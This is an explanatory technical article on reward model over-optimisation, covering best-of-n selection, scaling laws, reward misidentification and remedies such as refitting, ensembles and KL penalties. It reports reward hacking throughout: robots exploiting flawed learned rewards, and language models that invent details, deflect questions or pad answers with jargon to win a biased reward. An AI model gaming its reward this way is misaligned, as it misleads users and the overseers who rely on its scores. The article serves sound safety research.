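A learned reward is an estimate, so it overrates some attempts and underrates others. These errors roughly cancel in a random sample, but training shifts the policy towards the attempts with the highest scores. An attempt can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and stronger optimisation finds more of both. Over-optimisation begins when the harm from the overrated attempts outweighs the gain from the good ones, so the true reward falls while the learned reward keeps rising.

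### Choosing the best of n answers

Best-of-n shows the mechanism without the complications of training. Let G be the true reward of an answer and P its learned reward, each scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z

where Z is independent noise with a mean of zero. The selection depends only on P, so Z also averages zero for the chosen answer. The chosen answer's expected true reward is therefore ρ times the expected highest P among the n answers.

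In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) interpret the correlation as an exchange rate between computation and quality. A perfect judge who picks from 100 answers gains 2.51 standard deviations on average, and a judge with a correlation of 0.5 gains half as much. The weaker judge needs about 32 answers to match a perfect judge who picks from four.

In this model, increasing n always helps, but more slowly than with a perfect judge. For true reward to fall as n grows requires a different kind of error. Suppose another judge scores 999 answers in 1,000 perfectly but overrates the remaining one by a huge amount that varies from case to case and is unrelated to quality. Whenever such an answer is among the n, this judge picks it, and its true reward is only average. The table gives the expected true reward of the chosen answer.

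| n | Perfect judge | Correlation of 0.5 | Rare, huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 0.00 |

The judge with rare errors ranks 99.9% of random pairs correctly, and the judge with a correlation of 0.5 ranks 67% correctly. But when choosing from 1,000 answers, the less accurate judge picks a better one.

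*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If the errors are heavy-tailed, independent of the true reward, and have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, selecting for ever higher learned reward brings the expected true reward back to its starting level. If the errors are independent and their tails are light enough, the expected true reward keeps rising, and it rises without limit if the true reward is unbounded.

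Kwa and colleagues examined two language reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. This suggests that the most extreme failure is less likely, but they acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

### The curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a fixed reward model with six billion parameters as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each small model and scored the results with the large one.

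They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy. For best-of-n that distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Two formulas fitted the gain in true reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at a KL distance of 4, or about 150 answers, and disappear at about 24 million answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000, which is a stronger test than fitting a curve afterwards.

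Larger reward models led to higher peaks in true reward. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, so the improvement came from a smaller β. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted preferences little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons raised the true reward substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, perhaps because its true reward started higher, but that reward peaked at almost the same distance.

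Methods such as DPO, which leave out the reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true reward.

An imperfect reward does not always produce a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a learned reward that is too high by the same amount everywhere, which leaves every ranking intact. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects. In program-writing tasks, Reddy M and Karmakar found that the quality of a weak judge's choices in a small artificial language peaked near n = 512 and then fell. In a richer language, a weak judge's choices levelled off, while a stronger judge's were still improving at n = 4,096.

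### What more comparisons can buy

The 2022 formulas do not say how far a policy can safely go with a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for normally distributed true rewards:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit on the policy's gain in true reward has two parts. First, a policy that stays within KL distance K of its starting point cannot gain more than σ√(2K), where σ is the spread of true rewards, even with a perfect reward. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, about 2pM of the compared answers are relevant, and the comparisons can only help to find the best of those. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), moving farther from the starting point adds risk without raising the limit.

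To test this, they trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. For the smallest reward model, a curve proportional to √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 80.3% for a curve proportional to √M. The trend was similar when random noise changed a third of the labels.

If p stays the same and is not too small, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 41%. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, so they don't show whether a policy trained by reinforcement learning follows the same curve.

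Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, did train policies that way, with three families of language model. True reward levelled off, and between 41% and 66% of the gain in learned reward had no matching gain in true reward.

### High test accuracy and a bad policy

Engineers usually check a reward model on comparisons held back from training. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show that this check can reveal very little. For three simulated robot tasks, they generated 52,326 comparisons from a known true reward and gave the reward network all the information needed to recover it. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

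| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the failing policy earned more learned reward than the successful one, so the fault was in the learned reward, not in how reinforcement learning optimised it. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification.

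In most of the feeding robot's recorded attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but in these recordings the signed difference between their positions predicted the preferences almost as well. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot minimised it by moving the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the learned reward correctly gave low scores to attempts in which the arm merely folded up, but it gave high scores when the arm folded up and then spun very fast. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, improved the result drastically.

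For example, suppose the delivery robot's learned reward is the correct −1 for every move, except that moves into one square earn +2. If one move in 1,000 in the test data enters that square, the average error is only 0.003 per move. But stepping into the square and out again earns 1 point every two moves, so the best policy under this reward repeats this forever and never delivers the parcel.

Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that this gap between a reward model's error and the resulting policy's regret is general. If the data cover every state and action, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow a reward model to achieve that error and still lead to a policy with high regret. This can also happen with a KL penalty.

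A low average error limits the error on a single move only if the data cover that move. If every move makes up at least a share p of the data, an average error of ε means the error on any one move is at most ε/p. With ε = 0.003 and p = 0.001, that bound is 3 points, which is the error in the example. Halving the average error or doubling the share of the rarest move would halve the bound.

A better test therefore gives more weight to the errors that training will exploit. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that weighting ranking errors by their harm made accuracy a more reliable predictor of which reward model would produce the better language model. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a visual reward model for robots whose evaluation hid its errors on the attempts that optimisation amplifies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models that reason before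 judging do better on validation data than those that don't, but that their lead shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains on them.

### Errors that come from the judges

Even a reward model that fits its data perfectly repeats the judges' mistakes. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, studied these with six simulated judges on two walking and two manipulation tasks. One judge always picked the clip with the higher true reward. The others each had a single weakness:

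- choosing at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities;
- giving the wrong answer 10% of the time;
- skipping pairs in which neither clip was good;
- calling close pairs equal;
- giving more weight to the end of a clip.

Wrong answers, whether from random choice or mistakes, often led to poor policies. Skipping pairs or calling them equal did much less damage. On a four-legged walker, it worked better than perfect answers, perhaps because forced choices don't show how much the two options differ, as in Private Eye. Mistakes did more harm than Ibarz and colleagues had found in most Atari games, so tolerance for label noise probably depends on the task and the number of comparisons.

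Random mistakes partly cancel as data accumulate, but shared biases do not. A common bias is to reward the signs of good work. Wang and colleagues trained policies on two reward models of equal accuracy, neither of which checked facts. One gave high scores to confident, specific claims, and in 97% to 100% of test questions, policies trained on it invented details about things that do not exist. The other gave high scores to displays of diligence, and policies trained on it deflected 67% to 98% of factual questions. An engineer could not have predicted from the models' accuracy which failure to expect, because it was the same for both.

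*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions. After training with GRPO, a model's answers contained more citations and legal jargon and were 86 words longer on average. Accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points.

Judges also become less reliable as the attempts approach or exceed their own ability. Reddy M and Karmakar had two language models judge Python programs without running them, then ran the programs to see which worked. With two programs to choose from, the weaker judge's choices earned 84% of what perfect choices would have earned. With 32 programs, this fell to 73%. The stronger judge's figure fell only from 86% to 82%, which may be chance. No one had written the programs to deceive the judges, but the weaker judge's largest overestimate among 32 programs still averaged 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1.

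Human experts face the same difficulty when they compare attempts that look excellent. A learned reward should be most useful here, because a policy must improve on such attempts to surpass its demonstrator. If the expert cannot tell which of two excellent attempts is better, they will choose based on something visible, such as polish, and the reward model will learn to reward polish.

Hiring better-qualified judges changes the labels, though how much depends on how the labels are used. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed 10,461 comparisons of language model answers, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons. To avoid resolving disagreements within a pair, Jha looked at the 2,885 comparisons on which the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowd workers. The experts' verdict still differed from the crowd's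 on 23.6% of these, and the two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2%. In most of the other disagreements between the groups, one group called a tie.

Both groups nevertheless ranked the six models in the same order, because many of the differences cancelled out in the averages. A reward model learns from individual items, so it may not benefit from this cancellation, but Jha did not train one to test this. Three language models used as judges agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points, so an automatic judge used in place of experts may apply standards closer to the crowd's.

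### When no single reward fits

Disagreement can remain even if every judge is careful and consistent. Suppose three doctors rank three replies to a patient:

| Doctor | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

Two of the three doctors prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can match these majorities, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives the three replies equal rewards and predicts a 50% split on every pair, although the doctors split two to one.

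An incomplete data set can hide the problem, and which option the model ranks first then depends on which pairs the doctors compared. If they compare only A with B and B with C, the model fits the answers perfectly, puts A first and predicts that doctors prefer A to C 80% of the time, although two thirds actually prefer C.

One common adjustment, described by Liu and colleagues, gives each judge a reliability parameter that multiplies the difference in reward. This reduces the influence of careless judges, but it still assumes all judges want the same thing. Separate rewards for individuals or groups avoid that assumption, but someone then has to decide, on grounds other than statistics, whose reward the policy should maximise.

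Another approach drops the reward and models the probability that one answer beats another. The policy then maximises how often its answers beat those of a reference policy, minus a KL penalty. This objective still makes sense when preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, but the best answer then depends on the reference policy. It is C if that policy always gives A, and B if it always gives C. Only an equal mixture of the three draws against every policy. Liu and colleagues give theoretical reasons for such methods, mainly that they need weaker assumptions, rather than measured gains.

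### Remedies and the faults they address

**Fresh judgements** correct errors that appear in the reward model as the policy moves away from the original data. Ibarz and colleagues saw true scores collapse in three games when they froze the reward model. Reddy M and Karmakar repeated the test with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, which they trained with GRPO on Python problems for 400 steps. They trained the reward model on 1,600 tested programs and, in two of the runs, refitted it every 25 steps using a tenth of the newest programs. True reward is the programs' score on their tests.

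| Source of reward | Highest true reward | Final true reward | Final learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 0.617 | 0.063 | 0.615 |
| Refitted to a language model's verdicts | 0.635 | 0.288 | 0.530 |
| Refitted to test results | 0.665 | 0.397 | 0.528 |
| Tests on every program, no reward model | 0.687 | 0.460 | – |

Refitting the reward model prevented most of the collapse, and it helped more with accurate labels than with an automatic judge's. The policy trained on the tests themselves also ended below its peak, so over-optimisation does not explain the whole decline in the other runs. The experiment used a deliberately simple reward model and ran each method once, and its labels were test results rather than human comparisons.

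In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation decreased with each round of new comparisons, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, though it limited flexibility.

The choice of which attempts to label also matters. In their richer artificial language, Reddy M and Karmakar found that 300 labels on the programs the judge currently ranked highest were more useful than 3,000 labels on random programs. The advantage disappeared for real Python code. Wang and colleagues compared ways of auditing a policy and penalising it for unearned reward. For the same expected penalty, frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones, and auditing at random was as efficient as choosing targets.

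**The KL penalty** guards against errors in the learned reward far from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the reference policy, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. The penalty's usefulness therefore depends on how well the engineer estimates the distance at which the true reward peaks.

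A KL penalty also fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the reference policy gives some worthless answer once in a million times, and the reward model scores that answer at 10,000. A policy that gives it 1% of the time has a KL distance of only about 0.08, yet its average learned reward rises by about 100. Kwa and colleagues searched for such answers in the 7-billion-parameter reward model and found none that raised the reward enough to justify the KL distance. Giving the best one they found 1% of the time would require a KL distance of about 13 and raise the average learned reward by roughly 0.02.

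**Ensembles and pessimism** address gaps in data coverage. The engineer trains several reward models and scores each attempt by their lowest estimate, or by their average estimate minus a penalty for disagreement. An attempt then gets a high reward only if all the models rate it highly. According to Aouad and colleagues, Banghua Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023 that a policy trained on the ordinary fitted reward can fail where a pessimistic version succeeds, provided the data have enough coverage.

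*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) supports the method, but Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded the same year that ensembles reduce the exploitation of errors without eliminating it. Models trained on the same comparisons do not err independently. If they did, three models that each overrate an answer 1% of the time would all overrate it only one time in a million. Every model in an ensemble for the feeding robot could learn the same signed difference, and their agreement would then be easy to mistake for confidence.

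**Bayesian rewards** extend this idea to thousands of reward functions that fit the same rankings. The worst-case scores across these functions exposed an idle policy in Beam Rider but at first favoured one in Breakout. Brown and colleagues also tested the method on four human recordings of Beam Rider. In one, the player moved and fired as if playing but tried not to hit anything. The predicted average and worst-case scores both ranked this recording below one played badly but in earnest, and above one in which the player sought out enemy fire. The true scores gave the same order, so at least in Beam Rider, the inferred reward did not simply treat activity as success.

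### When imitation is the safer choice

Imitation also fails, but its training does not search for failures. A clone makes mistakes where it has learned the expert's behaviour incorrectly or lacks data, and these are not systematically the mistakes that fool a judge. In the itch-scratching task, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded about 1% of the time, while a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 97% of the time. Tien and colleagues did not test a clone of the better policy, but it could have made many errors and still succeeded more than 1% of the time.

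Staying close to the expert doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a clone's errors can compound. Clones can also learn to rely on the wrong cue, and Tien and colleagues cite earlier work in which giving an imitator more information made it perform worse.

A simple calculation shows when the lower risk is worth more than the possible gain. Suppose a policy trained on the learned reward either improves on the clone by g or, with probability q, falls short of it by L. It does better on average only if

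q < g/(g + L)

If the delivery robot could save six moves per trip, and losing a parcel is as bad as 100 extra moves, the reward is worth optimising as long as q is below 5.7%. If a feeding robot could save ten seconds per meal, and an injury is as bad as 10,000 seconds of delay, q has to be below 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that q is this low, an engineer would need about 3,000 meals with simulated patients and no injuries.

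If a simulator or a competent judge can catch a bad policy before anyone uses it, L shrinks to the cost of a wasted training run, and even a risky reward is worth trying. Imitation is the better choice when failures are severe and show up only in use, when the demonstrator is already close to the best possible performance, or when nobody can judge attempts that are better than the demonstrator's.

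Best-of-n sampling from a clone is a middle course between imitation and full optimisation. However wrong the reward model is, best-of-n can make any answer at most n times as likely as the clone made it. If the clone gives a dangerous answer once in a million times, best-of-10 gives it at most once in 100,000. With the judge in the first table that makes rare, huge errors, best-of-10 also achieves almost all the gain it would with a perfect judge.
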